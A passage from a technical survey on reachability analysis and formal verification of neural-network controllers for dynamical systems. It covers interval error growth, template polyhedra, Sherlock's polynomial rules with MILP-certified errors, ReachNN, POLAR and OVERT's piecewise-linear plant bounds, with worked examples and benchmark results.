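| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

This range is already exact, so computing it more precisely cannot help. Even the relaxed joint problem, which describes the network only loosely, gives 0.75, while the exact range gives 2. Everett and colleagues rely on this in their linear programs, whose output bounds vary with the state.

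Another way to keep the link is to make the plant part of the network. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for plants whose update is affine (linear plus a constant) by adding "copy neurons" that carry the state through each layer alongside the controller's neurons. In the example, the output of a neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ is $x + 1$ throughout $[-1, 1]$, so one network with three neurons can output $x + 2u$. The output range of that network is the next reachable set, and Sherlock could compute it without modification.

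### Why the error compounds

A linear plant with one state variable shows how fast the error grows. Let the plant be $x' = ax + bu$ and the controller be $u = -kx$ with $k > 0$. The closed loop multiplies the width of a set by $|a - bk|$ at each step. The direct combination adds the contributions of the state and the control, so it multiplies the width by $|a| + |b|k$ instead. In the unclipped part of the example, where $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $k = 1$, the true factor is 1 and the computed factor is 3.

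A small initial set only delays the growth. From $[0.245, 0.255]$, the computed widths over the next four steps are 0.03, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.81, while the true width stays at 0.01. An initial set ten times narrower delays the growth by about two more steps.

With several state variables, one can compare volumes. A linear plant $x' = Ax + Bu$ with a fixed input multiplies the volume of a set by $|\det A|$. The set that the direct combination computes contains the result for every fixed input in $U_t$, so its volume is at least $|\det A|$ times that of the previous set. If $|\det A| \ge 1$, the computed volume never shrinks, however well the controller works. Most controllers are meant to bring the state towards a target, and the method cannot show this for such a plant.

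### The failure on TORA

TORA, the rotating mass introduced earlier, is a nonlinear plant with this property. Its equations are

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 + 0.1\sin(x_3), \qquad \dot{x}_3 = x_4, \qquad \dot{x}_4 = u,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the position and velocity of an oscillating platform and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are the angle and angular speed of the mass mounted on it. No variable appears in its own rate of change, so for any fixed input the motion preserves volume. Over one control period $x_4$ changes by exactly $u$. If the analysis knows only a range for $u$, the width of that range adds to the width of $x_4$ at every step and never decays.

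Dutta and colleagues tried the direct combination on this plant in 2019. They used Sherlock for the ranges and Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations, for the motion between control steps. The initial box for the 300-neuron controller was only 0.01 wide in each variable:

$$x_1 \in [0.6, 0.61], \quad x_2 \in [-0.7, -0.69], \quad x_3 \in [-0.4, -0.39], \quad x_4 \in [0.59, 0.6].$$

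The aim was to cover 20 control steps. After two, the overestimation had grown so large that Flow* could not continue.

Chen, one of the researchers, later noted in *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2022) that Flow* handled the differential equations well and that Sherlock's intervals were exact. The error arose because the control input at each step is a function of the initial state, and an interval discards that function. *ReachNN* (2019) likewise concludes that a closed-loop analysis must describe how the controller maps inputs to outputs, as well as the range. When Dutta and colleagues replaced the range with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the analysis of the same example ran past 20 steps.

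They also ran the direct combination on ten benchmarks with two to four state variables, controllers of 56 to 500 neurons and horizons of 20 to 100 control steps, and it failed on all ten. One of these was TORA again, with an initial box ten times as wide. The researchers picked the benchmarks to demonstrate their own method, and they don't report how many steps the analysis completed before each failure, so readers can't tell whether some cases came close to finishing.

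Faster range tools have not solved the problem. *POLAR-Express* (2023) paired Flow* with α,β-CROWN, which verifies standalone networks efficiently, and found that the loose sets slowed the computation of later steps.

### Where a range is enough

A tight enough range can prove that commands stay within an actuator's limits. If the example's motor accepts inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the exact range proves that the controller's output stays within these limits for every state in $[-1, 1]$, but the LP range of ±0.625 is too wide to prove this.

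Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, check such limits with one MILP per limit. They also show how to enforce them by adding two layers to the network, which compute

$$s(v) = \max\bigl(u_{\max} - u_{\min} - \max(u_{\max} - v,\, 0),\; 0\bigr) + u_{\min},$$

where $v$ is the original output. With limits of −1 and 1, an output of 3 becomes 1, an output of −4 becomes −1, and 0.3 stays 0.3. The modified controller respects the limits at every state, so that part needs no further proof.

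The direct combination can also work when the plant settles largely on its own. For $x' = 0.5x + 0.2u$ with the same clipped controller, the growth factor $|a| + |b|k$ is 0.7. Starting from a radius of 1, the direct combination gives radii of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.28 over three steps, while the true radii are 0.4, 0.12 and 0.036. The enclosure is loose but shrinks, so it may be enough for a requirement with some margin.

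A short horizon can have the same effect. In the original example, suppose the state starts in $[0.245, 0.255]$ and must stay within 0.6 of zero. The direct combination proves this for three steps, with a largest computed state of 0.385. At the fourth step the largest computed state is 0.655, so the proof fails.

### From ranges to stability proofs

Karg and Lucia combine the range check with a joint problem to prove properties that hold forever. Suppose every output over a set $X$ respects the actuator limits and every state in $X$ moves to a state in $X$. Then every later step also starts in $X$, and $X$ is called control-invariant. If every state in $X$ also satisfies the state constraints, one step of analysis proves safety for all time.

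The range covers only the first condition. For the second, their MILP includes the state, the network and the plant together, and maximizes the next state in the direction of each face of $X$. A $k$-step version keeps every step symbolic and bounds the state after the last one.

They use the longer version to prove asymptotic stability, meaning that the state converges to its target. Near the target, the network computes a single affine function. If this function has no offset and stabilizes the plant, every state in some invariant region around the target converges. So proving that all starting states enter this region within $k$ steps proves that they all converge.

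Their test case had two state variables and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They adjusted the last layer so that the controller matched a standard linear controller near the target, because the trained network did not bring the system exactly to the target. They then solved the one-step problem to show that the ten-sided initial set was invariant, and the six-step problem to show that every trajectory reached the stable region.

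The direct combination could not have proved invariance in this example. The paper calls the plant a double integrator, but the matrix it gives for $A$ is a rotation by one radian, which describes an undamped oscillator. A rotation preserves area, and letting the input vary over an interval adds to it, so the computed set is larger than the initial set and cannot fit inside it. The joint problem succeeds because it pairs each state with the input the controller gives for that state. However, the example is small, and the plant is linear, so its equations can be encoded exactly in the MILP.

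### Template polyhedra

A joint problem removes the error within a step, but the wrapping effect between steps remains if each result is a box. Template polyhedra reduce it by allowing more directions. A template is a fixed list of linear expressions $c_j \cdot x$ in the state variables, and the solver finds the smallest and largest value of each one after the step:

$$\ell_j \le c_j \cdot x' \le u_j.$$

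If the list contains only the variables themselves, the result is a box. Adding the sum and difference of every pair gives an octagon. In the earlier example of a plant that rotates its state by 45° per step, boxes grew from a half-width of 1 to 16 in eight steps. An octagon fits the rotated square $|x + y| \le \sqrt{2}$, $|x - y| \le \sqrt{2}$ exactly, so the half-width only alternates between $\sqrt{2}$ and 1. For a rotation by 30°, the octagon would no longer fit exactly.

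The extra directions take more solver time. With $n$ state variables, an octagon requires solving $2n^2$ optimization problems per step, compared with $2n$ for a box. For a plant with four state variables, that is 32 instead of 8.

In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), Dutta, Jha and colleagues applied templates to plants modeled as ReLU networks, which were trained on simulated data. Sherlock can then treat the closed loop as one network and bound each expression in the template. On seven systems with two to four state variables, computing the reachable sets took between 7.5 seconds and 63 minutes on a 24-core server. The proofs cover the learned model of the plant, not the differential equations that generated the data.

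The paper also claims that, with a solver tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the bounds after $i$ steps lie within $i\varepsilon$ of the best possible ones. This cannot hold for every template. For example, a ReLU network can compute a 45° rotation exactly, but with a box template and $\varepsilon = 0$, the computed half-width after eight steps is 16, while the true half-width is 1. The tolerance limits the error of each optimization, but replacing the reachable set with the template shape at each step adds further error.

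The best directions depend on the property being proved, and adding more can make a proof harder. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, looked for proofs over unlimited time, which are complete when a newly computed set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. Their controllers choose between discrete actions, so they solved a separate set of MILPs for each action, with constraints requiring the network to choose that action.

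One of their problems is adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes bound the two positions separately and not the distance between the cars, so the computed set includes a collision. Octagons also bound the distance, which rules out the collision, but they still bound the absolute positions. These increase for as long as the cars drive, so no later set ever fits inside the earlier ones. A template designed by hand bounds the distance and the difference in speed and leaves the absolute positions unbounded. With it, Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 controllers safe within 300 seconds each. With a sensor error of up to 0.05, they proved only five safe.

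On a bouncing-ball problem, boxes were enough for all 11 controllers. On cart-pole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, boxes and octagons over all four variables failed every time. An octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity proved four of six controllers safe with a time step of 0.001 and three with a time step of 0.02.

Bacci and colleagues also tried range analysis. For each action, they computed the ranges of observations for which the network, taken alone, outputs that action, and used these ranges as switching rules for the plant. No run produced a proof, either because the computed set included unsafe states or because time ran out.

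Someone still has to choose the template directions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses template polyhedra, but its refinement method requires every state variable to be bounded. That rules out the cruise-control template, which succeeds by leaving the positions unbounded.

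## Replacing the network by a polynomial with a certified error

One MILP can encode the state, the network and the plant when linear constraints can describe the plant exactly, but most nonlinear differential equations have no such description. Flow* can enclose their solutions, but it computes with polynomials, so the control input must be a polynomial in the state. In 2019, Dutta and colleagues replaced the network with a polynomial rule, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. They compute a new rule at each control step, valid only over the current set of states.

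They also considered a more literal translation of the closed loop into a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between several differential equations. Each linear region of the network would be a separate mode, whereas a polynomial rule covers many regions at once. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the analysis would have to intersect curved sets with the boundaries between regions, which loses precision.

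### One control period

A Taylor model is a polynomial $p$ over a box $D$ together with an interval $I$. It encloses a function $f$ if $f(x) \in p(x) + I$ for every $x$ in $D$, so a polynomial rule is a Taylor model of the network. Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their intervals, and similar procedures exist for multiplication and integration. Flow* stores the reachable set in the same form, with each state variable written as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval.

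For each control period, the method does the following:

1. Take the Taylor model $X_j$ of the states at the start of the period.
2. Evaluate the network at sample points in a box around $X_j$ and fit a polynomial $q_j$ to the results.
3. Compute an interval $J_j$ that contains $F(x) - q_j(x)$ for every $x$ in the box.
4. Substitute $X_j$ into the rule, which gives the control input $u_j = q_j(X_j) + J_j$ as another Taylor model.
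5. Let Flow* integrate the plant over the period with this input, in several shorter steps. The result at the end of the period is $X_{j+1}$.

Each of the shorter steps produces a flowpipe, a set that contains every state the plant passes through during that step. A safety proof therefore covers the whole period, not just the instants when the controller acts.

In the one-dimensional example, a straight line fitted by least squares to many evenly spread samples over $[-1, 1]$ has slope −0.6875 and never differs from the controller's output by more than 0.1875. The rule is $u \in -0.6875x + [-0.1875, 0.1875]$, and the next state is

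$$x' = x + 2u \in -0.375x + [-0.375,\ 0.375].$$

Its radius is 0.75, compared with 2 when the ranges are combined directly. If the line is refit over each new interval in the next steps, the computed radius rises to 0.81 and stays there. This is looser than the true radius of 0.5, but the computed radius no longer grows without limit.

With several state variables, the polynomials also reduce the wrapping effect. For the plant that rotates its state by 45° per step, the polynomials equal the starting coordinates again after eight steps, so the half-width is 1 instead of 16. Wrapping can still enlarge the intervals as each step transforms them. Flow* can keep a queue of these intervals in symbolic form, and Dutta and colleagues used this option with a queue size of 200.

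### Fitting the polynomial

A polynomial of degree $k$ is linear in its coefficients $c$, so ordinary least squares can fit it. Dutta and colleagues found that this often gave large coefficients, which made the error analysis expensive. They therefore used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\min_c \ \sum_i \bigl(F(x_i) - p(x_i; c)\bigr)^2 + \gamma\, c^T c.$$

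The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The polynomial is fitted one degree at a time, starting with a linear function, then a purely quadratic one fitted to the residual, and so on until the largest residual at the samples is within a tolerance.

The staged fit is not the same as fitting all coefficients together. The example shows the difference at degree 3, with many evenly spread samples and no penalty. (The quadratic stage adds nothing, because the controller's output changes sign with its input.)

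| Fit over $[-1, 1]$ | Polynomial | Largest error | Radius after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $-0.688x$ | 0.188 | 0.750 |
| Cubic, in stages | $-0.688x + 0.098x^3$ | 0.169 | 0.536 |
| Cubic, all at once | $-1.057x + 0.615x^3$ | 0.059 | 0.525 |

The staged cubic has a much smaller curved term than the other cubic and almost three times the error, yet the two cubics give next sets of nearly the same size. The size of the next set depends on the combined effect of the polynomial and the error after both have passed through the plant, and the regression is done without using the plant. Either cubic is enough to prove that the state stays within 0.6 of zero at the first step, but the line is not.

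### Bounding the error

The errors at the sample points do not bound the error between them, so the method needs the largest and smallest values of $F(x) - p(x)$ over the whole box $D$. Computing these exactly is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, because each unstable ReLU adds an on-off choice and the polynomial adds products of variables. According to Dutta and colleagues, such a problem is far too large for existing solvers even when the network is tiny.

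They avoid it by putting a piecewise-linear function $f$ between the polynomial and the network. It consists of boxes that cover $D$ and one linear function per box, and it stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $p$. The construction works as follows:

1. Pick a point in the part of $D$ that no box covers yet, and take the tangent to $p$ at that point as the linear function.
2. Start with a small box of width $\delta$ around the point. Check with interval methods that $p$ and the tangent differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in it.
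3. Try to push each side of the box outwards by $\delta$. Keep the move if the larger box stays inside the uncovered part and passes the same check. Otherwise, stop moving that side.
4. When no side can move, store the box with its tangent, remove it from the uncovered part and return to step 1.

For the cubic $-1.057x + 0.615x^3$, the tangent at 0 is $-1.057x$, and the gap between them is $0.615x^3$. With tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and step size $\delta = 0.08$, the box grows from $[-0.04, 0.04]$ to $[-0.36, 0.36]$. The next step would move a side to 0.44, where the gap of 0.052 exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the box stops growing.

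The interval check never underestimates the gap, so every box it accepts is valid. Dutta and colleagues prove that the starting box passes whenever $\delta \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/(m^* n)}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $m^*$ is the largest curvature of $p$ over $D$. Their proof uses an interval check that they found cumbersome to implement, so their tool instead uses affine arithmetic, a form of interval arithmetic that tracks linear dependence between quantities. If a starting box fails, the tool raises $\varepsilon$. Boxes already stored remain valid because they meet a stricter tolerance.

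#### Splitting the polynomial

Boxes become impractical in high dimensions. With ten cells per axis, a grid over 17 state variables has $10^{17}$ cells. But each term of a quadratic polynomial has at most two variables, so the polynomial can be written as a sum of polynomials in two variables each. The 17 variables form 136 pairs, and a 100-cell grid for each pair gives 13,600 cells in total, before they are merged into larger boxes.

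If the sum has $J$ parts, each part gets its own piecewise-linear function with tolerance $\varepsilon/J$, so the total deviation stays within $\varepsilon$. The same approach works for cubics with three variables per part, but it becomes less useful as the degree rises, which is one reason to prefer low degrees.

#### One binary variable per piece

With the polynomial out of the way, everything left is piecewise linear. The MILP contains the ReLU encoding of the network, with output $y$, and an encoding of the stand-in, with output $z$. For piece $j$, with box $[a_j, b_j]$ and linear function $c_j^T x + d_j$, a binary variable $l_j$ is 1 if the piece applies. Writing $D = [a_D, b_D]$, the constraints are

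$$\sum_j l_j = 1, \qquad a_j l_j + a_D(1 - l_j) \le x \le b_j l_j + b_D(1 - l_j),$$

$$c_j^T x + d_j - 2M(1 - l_j) \ \le\ z\ \le\ c_j^T x + d_j + 2M(1 - l_j).$$

The first constraint selects exactly one piece. For that piece, the second constraint confines $x$ to its box and the third sets $z$ to its linear function. For every other piece, the second constraint only requires $x$ to be in $D$. The third excludes nothing for these pieces, provided that every piece is at most $M$ in absolute value on $D$, because $z$ then differs from any piece by at most $2M$. On a face that two boxes share, the solver may choose either piece without affecting soundness, because both are within $\varepsilon$ of the polynomial there.

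Sherlock's combination of local search and MILP queries then finds an interval $[a, b]$ that contains $y - z$ over the whole box. Since $F - p = (F - f) + (f - p)$, adding the two errors gives

$$F(x) - p(x) \in [a - \varepsilon,\ b + \varepsilon] \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Adding the errors separately can make the certified error larger than the true error. The interval $[a, b]$ can already extend past the true error range by $\varepsilon$ at each end, and the last step adds another $\varepsilon$, so each end can be too wide by $2\varepsilon$, plus the small tolerance of the search. For the cubic with a true error of 0.059, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ could therefore give a certified error of 0.159. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this excess but requires more pieces and more binary variables.

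A poor fit cannot make the result unsound, because the MILP searches the whole box and does not use the samples. Suppose the example controller has the 0.001-wide spike at $x = -0.7495$ from the earlier discussion of sampling, and every sample misses it. The regression returns the same line as before, but the MILP finds a gap of 0.485 at the tip of the spike. The upper end of the error interval therefore rises from 0.19 to about 0.49, which makes the rule looser but keeps the spike inside it.

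### A worked step on TORA

For TORA, Dutta and colleagues start one run from a box that is 0.1 wide in every variable and centred on $x_1 = 0.65$, $x_2 = -0.65$, $x_3 = -0.35$ and $x_4 = 0.55$.

The fitted polynomial has degree 2:

$$p = 0.62 + 1.01x_1 + 0.54x_2 - 0.69x_3 - 2.1x_4 + (\text{ten quadratic terms}).$$

No quadratic coefficient is larger than 0.00071. Over this box the ten quadratic terms add up to at most about 0.0011, while the certified error is 0.0178. A linear rule would have been almost as good here, although the controller has 300 neurons.

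The rule helps because it keeps the dependence of $u$ on $x_4$. The plant adds $u$ to $x_4$ over a full period, so the coefficient of $x_4$ in the new $x_4$ is $1 - 2.1 = -1.1$, where the $-2.1$ comes from $u$. The rule gives the new $x_4$ a half-width of about 0.19. With only the output range, the half-widths of $x_4$ and $u$ would add up to about 0.25 or more.

After 0.1 time units, the computed set is 0.1 wide in $x_1$ and 0.11 wide in each of the other variables. The printed figures are rounded and are not valid bounds. For example, they give a range of 0.53 to 0.63 for $x_1$, but the platform reaches about $x_1 = 0.636$ when it starts from $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = -0.6$.

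### Ten systems

The main experiment used the ten plants on which the direct combination had failed, with controllers that imitate model predictive control. Nine have a disturbance in the input or the dynamics, roughly between ±0.0001 and ±0.01, and TORA has a disturbance of ±0.001 added to its control input. All polynomial rules had degree 2. The computations ran on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor.

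| System | States | Neurons | Control steps | Largest error | Time (s) | Share in error MILP | Share in Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 30 | 0.66 | 6.5 | 14% | 81% |
| 2 | 2 | 156 | 50 | 0.2 | 46.0 | 42% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 100 | 0.019 | 40.4 | 11% | 86% |
| 4 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.037 | 21.8 | 62.6% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.00007 | 19.5 | 44.7% | 50.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 106 | 50 | 0.027 | 15.3 | 12% | 82.7% |
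| 7 | 3 | 500 | 20 | 0.012 | 57.4 | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 | 25 | 0.06 | 13.1 | 13.3% | 75.3% |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.068 | 36.7 | 80% | 16.1% |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.02 | 1,081 | 0.85% | 98.3% |

Flow* took more than half of the computation time on seven systems, and the MILP did on the other three. Regression and the construction of the piecewise-linear function together took at most 9%. That function needed between 4 and 156 pieces per control step, far fewer than the number of linear regions in the networks.

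Systems 7 and 10 both have 500 neurons, but the MILPs took about 2.7 seconds per control step for system 7 and 0.2 seconds for system 10. System 7 has two layers and an initial box 0.1 wide, while system 10 has one layer and a box at most 0.05 wide, so system 10 probably had fewer unstable neurons. The car took long because Flow* used Taylor models of order 30 for it, compared with 4 or 5 for the other plants.

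The paper sets out to prove that every state variable stays within $[-2, 2]$. This cannot be true of system 10, the car, whose first variable starts between 9.5 and 9.55, so the result there can only be a computed reachable set. As evidence that the flowpipes are tight, the paper plots simulated trajectories inside them for all ten systems, but it does not quantify how loose they are.

The largest example is a quadrotor with 17 state variables, analyzed over 10 time units. Nine variables start in intervals of width 0.01 and the other eight at a single value. Dutta and colleagues report that the error in the piecewise-linear approximations stayed below 0.00018, but they give no run time. The network's one output acts on the vertical acceleration, while fixed linear feedback terms in the equations steady the rotation. The example shows that the method can handle many state variables when the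 starting set is tiny, but it is weaker evidence about networks that control many things at once.

In a short demonstration paper from the same conference, Dutta and colleagues also use the results to improve controllers. If the reachable set touches an unsafe region, the overlap may come only from overapproximation, so they use a gradient-based search with random restarts to look for a real trajectory that violates the requirement. They add any violating trajectories to the training data, retrain the controller and repeat the analysis until it passes or training fails.

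### Where the method struggles

The first limitation Dutta and colleagues list is large initial sets. A low-degree polynomial fits a network with many kinks badly over a large box. Raising the degree helps, but a general polynomial in 17 variables has 171 coefficients at degree 2 and 26,334 at degree 5. Splitting the box also helps. In the one-dimensional example, cutting $[-1, 1]$ at −0.5 and 0.5 leaves three intervals on which the network is linear, so each rule has zero error and the next set is exactly $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Splitting takes much more computation with more variables, because halving every side gives 16 boxes for four variables and 131,072 for 17.

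Diverging trajectories are harder to handle because errors from earlier steps are amplified. Suppose the closed loop multiplies distances between neighbouring states by $g$ at each step, and each rule's error adds $s$ to the radius. After 20 steps the errors have added about $5s$ if $g = 0.8$ and about $187s$ if $g = 1.2$. The real total is larger, because a wider set makes the next rule less accurate, which increases $s$. The quadrotor's trajectories spread apart locally before they converge, and the only remedy the paper offers is to split the state space.

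The restriction to a single output matters less. The paper defines its rule for one output, but the car in system 10 has two control inputs. One can fit a separate rule to each output, as *ReachNN* suggests for its own polynomials. This requires more MILPs, and combining the two error intervals into a box ignores any relation between the errors. On the car, the MILPs took under 1% of the running time.

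Dutta and colleagues say that the method extends to smooth activations through piecewise linearization, but in practice this can require many binary variables. With one per segment, 300 tanh neurons with ten segments each would need 3,000, plus any for the polynomial. In a 2022 lecture, Chen, who co-developed the method, listed the need for ReLU as a drawback, along with poor worst-case performance when the stand-in has too many pieces or the MILP is hard to solve.

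### What later tools kept

Later tools kept the idea of a local function with a certified error and mostly dropped the regression and the MILP. *ReachNN*, published the same year with Chen as a co-author, uses Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients come directly from the network's outputs at grid points. It bounds the error with a Lipschitz constant $L$ of the network. If the box has sides $[l_j, u_j]$ and the tool divides side $j$ into $p_j$ parts, the error is at most

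$$L\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{u_j - l_j}{p_j}\right)^2} + \max_k |P(c_k) - F(c_k)|,$$

where $P$ is the polynomial and the $c_k$ are the centres of the cells. Unlike a plain sample, this bound is sound, because the first term covers whatever the network can do between the centres.

In the one-dimensional example, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 joins the endpoints of the controller's graph, which gives $P(x) = -0.5x$. Its true error is 0.25, larger than the regression line's. But $x + 2P(x) = 0$, so the next set comes entirely from the error and has a radius of 0.5, which is exact. With 400 cells and $L = 2$, the product of the layers' norms, the certified error is at most 0.26 and the radius at most 0.52. The good result is partly luck, because this polynomial, like the regression line, is computed without using the plant.

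The approach works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including those that mix ReLU and tanh, but it can require many cells. With four state variables, halving the first term multiplies the number of cells by 16. On six systems with ReLU controllers, *ReachNN* and Sherlock both proved that the plant reaches its goal, but *ReachNN* took between 128 and 7,842 seconds and Sherlock between 3 and 139. A large $L$ can also make the method fail. On an inverted pendulum controlled by a network with a computed constant of 874.5, the error became too large by the tenth step. Retraining a replacement network with a constant of 14.7 fixed this, but the analysis then covers the replacement and not the original controller.

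*POLAR* (2021) replaces each activation function in the network with a polynomial in one variable plus an error interval, and propagates the resulting Taylor models layer by layer. This allows it to handle ReLU, which has no derivative at zero and so rules out ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic. The polynomials in the Taylor models depend only on the plant's initial state, so their size does not grow with the network, and the tool solves no optimization problem. However, errors from individual neurons accumulate, whereas Sherlock uses an MILP to measure one error for the whole network.

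In the 2022 lecture, Chen reported that *POLAR* took 2 to 16 seconds on six ReLU-controlled systems, while Sherlock took 3 to 143 and ReachNN\*, a later version of *ReachNN*, took 5 to 1,130. He co-wrote the papers on all three. Sherlock was sometimes nearly as fast as *POLAR*, taking 15 seconds against 13 on a controller with three layers of 100 neurons.

Other researchers kept the link between state and control in different forms. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) encloses both the network and a discrete-time plant in affine expressions with shared symbols, and caps the number of symbols to limit computation. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses sets that are images of a box under a polynomial map and can therefore have curved sides.

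Sherlock remained a point of comparison for some years. The files for reproducing a 2022 paper by Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *AAAI22_RE*, include separate instructions for running Sherlock and their own tool, JuliaReach. Sherlock's code is still public on GitHub under the account souradeep-111, along with the 2019 benchmarks and a second repository, sherlock_2. The account page gives no dates for the last changes, so it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the tool.

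## Bounding nonlinear plant dynamics with piecewise-linear relations

OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, does the reverse of Sherlock. Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial so that a solver for differential equations can use it. OVERT keeps the ReLU network exact and replaces the plant with piecewise-linear bounds, so that a MILP solver can handle both. The plant must be a discrete-time update rule

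$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

whose components may combine polynomials, sines, exponentials, maxima and similar functions. Because the bounds contain the true update rule, a proof about the bounds also holds for the rule.

### Splitting the rule into one-variable functions

Tight bounds are easy to construct for a function of one variable and hard to construct for a function of several. OVERT therefore starts by breaking each component of the update rule into small equations. For example, Sidrane and colleagues take

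$$f(x, y, z) = \sin(x^2 + y - \log z), \qquad 1 \le x, y, z \le 2.$$

The algorithm starts at the outermost operation, works inwards and gives every intermediate result its own variable:

$$v_1 = x^2, \quad v_2 = v_1 + y, \quad v_3 = \log z, \quad v_4 = v_2 - v_3, \quad f = \sin v_4.$$

Two of the five equations are sums or differences, which can be written exactly as linear constraints. The other three are nonlinear, but each has a single input. A maximum or minimum of two quantities is already piecewise linear, so it can also stay as it is.

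Each bound is valid only over an interval, so OVERT also tracks the range of every variable. Here $v_1$ lies in $[1, 4]$, $v_2$ in $[2, 6]$, $v_3$ in $[0, 0.69]$ and $v_4$ in $[1.31, 6]$.

The rewriting is exact. OVERT introduces error in the second step, where it replaces an equation such as $v_1 = x^2$ with two inequalities, $L(x) \le v_1 \le U(x)$, in which $L$ and $U$ are piecewise linear. Sidrane and colleagues call the result a relational overapproximation because it keeps the relation between $v_1$ and $x$ instead of reducing $v_1$ to a range.

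The expression $x^2 - x$ over $[0, 1]$ shows the benefit of using relations. Its true range is $[-0.25, 0]$, but subtracting the range of $x$ from the range of $x^2$ gives $[-1, 1]$. The line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies on or above the curve $v = x^2$, so $v \le x$. This single relation gives the exact maximum of $v - x$, which is 0.

Errors pass from one function to the next. If the bounds leave $x^2$ uncertain by 0.1, the sine's input is also uncertain by 0.1, which can add as much as 0.1 to the error from the sine's own bounds.

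#### Products

A product has two inputs and doesn't fit this scheme. OVERT rewrites it as

$$xy = \exp(\log x + \log y),$$

and a quotient as the same expression with a minus sign. That leaves two logarithms, a sum and an exponential. The logarithms need positive inputs, so OVERT first shifts and scales each factor to an interval $[\xi, 1 + \xi]$, where $\xi$ is a small positive constant. If $x = p + r\tilde{x}$ and $y = q + s\tilde{y}$, where $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the rescaled factors, then

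$$xy = pq + rq\,\tilde{x} + ps\,\tilde{y} + rs\,\tilde{x}\tilde{y}.$$

Only the last term still needs the logarithms.

The identity is exact, but bounding a product this way requires bounding three functions, and an error of 0.01 in each logarithm changes the product by about 2%. The logarithm is also steep near zero. With $\xi = 0.01$, its slope falls from 100 at the left end of the interval to about 1 at the right, so good bounds need closely spaced breakpoints at the left. For a car, the position update contains the speed times the cosine of the heading, which becomes four one-variable functions, each with its own gap between the upper and lower bounds.

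### Constructing the bounds

OVERT splits the interval of each one-variable function at its inflection points, so that the function is either convex or concave on each part. The sine in the example is concave from 1.31 to $\pi$ and convex from $\pi$ to 6. On a convex part, any secant (a straight line between two points of the graph) lies above the function between those points and any tangent lies below it, so secants form the upper bound and tangents form the lower bound. On a concave part, tangents form the upper bound and secants form the lower bound. OVERT chooses the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the function.

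#### Secants

Let $f$ be convex on $[a, b]$ and let the breakpoints be $a = x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_n = b$. The area under the secants is a sum of trapezoids:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_{i-1}) + f(x_i)}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

The area under $f$ itself does not depend on the breakpoints, so minimizing the gap means minimizing $A$. Let $c$ be one of the inner breakpoints, with neighbours $c^-$ on its left and $c^+$ on its right. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

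$$f'(c) = \frac{f(c^+) - f(c^-)}{c^+ - c^-}.$$

At each breakpoint, the slope of $f$ must equal the slope of the line that joins the two neighbouring breakpoints.

For $f(x) = x^2$ on $[0, 2]$, one secant gives the upper bound $2x$. The gap $2x - x^2$ is largest at $x = 1$, where it is 1. With two secants, the breakpoint $x_1$ is placed where the slope of $f$ equals its average slope between the neighboring breakpoints, here 0 and 2. This gives $2x_1 = (4 - 0)/2$, so $x_1 = 1$. The bound is $x$ on $[0, 1]$ and $3x - 2$ on $[1, 2]$, and the largest gap is 0.25, at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. For $x^2$ this condition spaces the breakpoints evenly, so $n$ secants leave a largest gap of $1/n^2$ on this interval.

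#### Tangents

OVERT bounds a convex function $f$ from below with tangents, so it must also choose where each tangent touches $f$. On a fixed piece, the midpoint is best because it maximizes the area under the tangent. The area under a line is its height at the midpoint times the width of the piece. A line below $f$ can be no higher than $f$ at the midpoint, and the tangent at the midpoint reaches that height.

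With midpoints as touching points, setting the derivative of the area to zero again gives a condition on each breakpoint $c$ and its two neighbours:

$$c = h\!\left(\frac{c^- + c}{2},\ \frac{c + c^+}{2}\right), \qquad h(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{\bigl(f(\alpha) - \alpha f'(\alpha)\bigr) - \bigl(f(\beta) - \beta f'(\beta)\bigr)}{f'(\beta) - f'(\alpha)}.$$

The formula $h(\alpha, \beta)$ gives the point where the tangents at $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cross. Neighbouring tangents therefore meet at the breakpoint between them, which makes the bound continuous.

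At the two ends of the interval, OVERT uses the tangents at $a$ and $b$ instead of the midpoint rule. The bound then equals the function at both ends, so the bounds on a convex part and a neighbouring concave part join without a jump.

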